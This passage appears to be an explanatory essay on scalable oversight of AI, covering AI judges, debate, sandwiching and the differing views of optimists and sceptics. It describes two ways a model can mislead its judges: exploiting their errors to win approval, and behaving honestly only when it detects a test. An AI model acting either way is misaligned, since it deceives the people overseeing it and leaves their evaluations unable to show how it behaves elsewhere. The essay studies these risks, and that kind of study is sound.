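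A mole's appearance does not depend on how the dermatologist judges it, whereas an AI trained for approval changes in whatever way raises its reward. Training therefore favours answers that exploit the judges' errors, which makes a judge's accuracy before training a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. A judge who is right on 95% of ordinary answers may be right much less often on answers that training has selected to please that judge, as happened to the AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

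An image classifier cannot behave differently in a test, because the photographs look the same there as in the clinic, but a capable language model may be able to tell from its instructions that someone is testing it. If it behaved well only when it detected a test, its results would be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Sandwiching is vulnerable to this because it uses questions with known answers, so a model that told the truth only when an expert could check would pass.

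### Optimists and sceptics

Irving and colleagues hope that debate can get honest information from systems far more capable than their judges, if lies are harder to defend than to expose. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had no solution to the reporter problem, but saw many unexplored approaches and little reason to think researchers were stuck. Holden Karnofsky takes a similar view of AI safety as a whole in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes. He considers the risk serious but rejects the idea that humanity is doomed if very powerful AI arrives before anyone has solved alignment.

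The recent experiments partly support this optimism. Better models can make better critics, and debate helped the most capable pairings in Elasky and colleagues' study. Kenton and colleagues also consider their results encouraging for debate. But both studies used problems with known answers, so the researchers could notice when a judge was failing and adjust the method.

Carro and colleagues are more doubtful about leaving oversight to weaker AI judges, since debate did not reliably help those judges. Recchia and colleagues expect people's own knowledge to become less useful as models improve, which would remove one of the main reasons people have done well in these tests.

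Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, also objected in the discussion of Christiano's post that a safe method could work and still lose out to unsafe ones, because a developer who aims only for capability will probably get more of it than one who also insists on safety. Dai added that failed research would not settle the matter, since optimists could always blame the particular method or the researchers. Christiano replied that he saw about a 50% chance that things would be fine without any coordination between developers.
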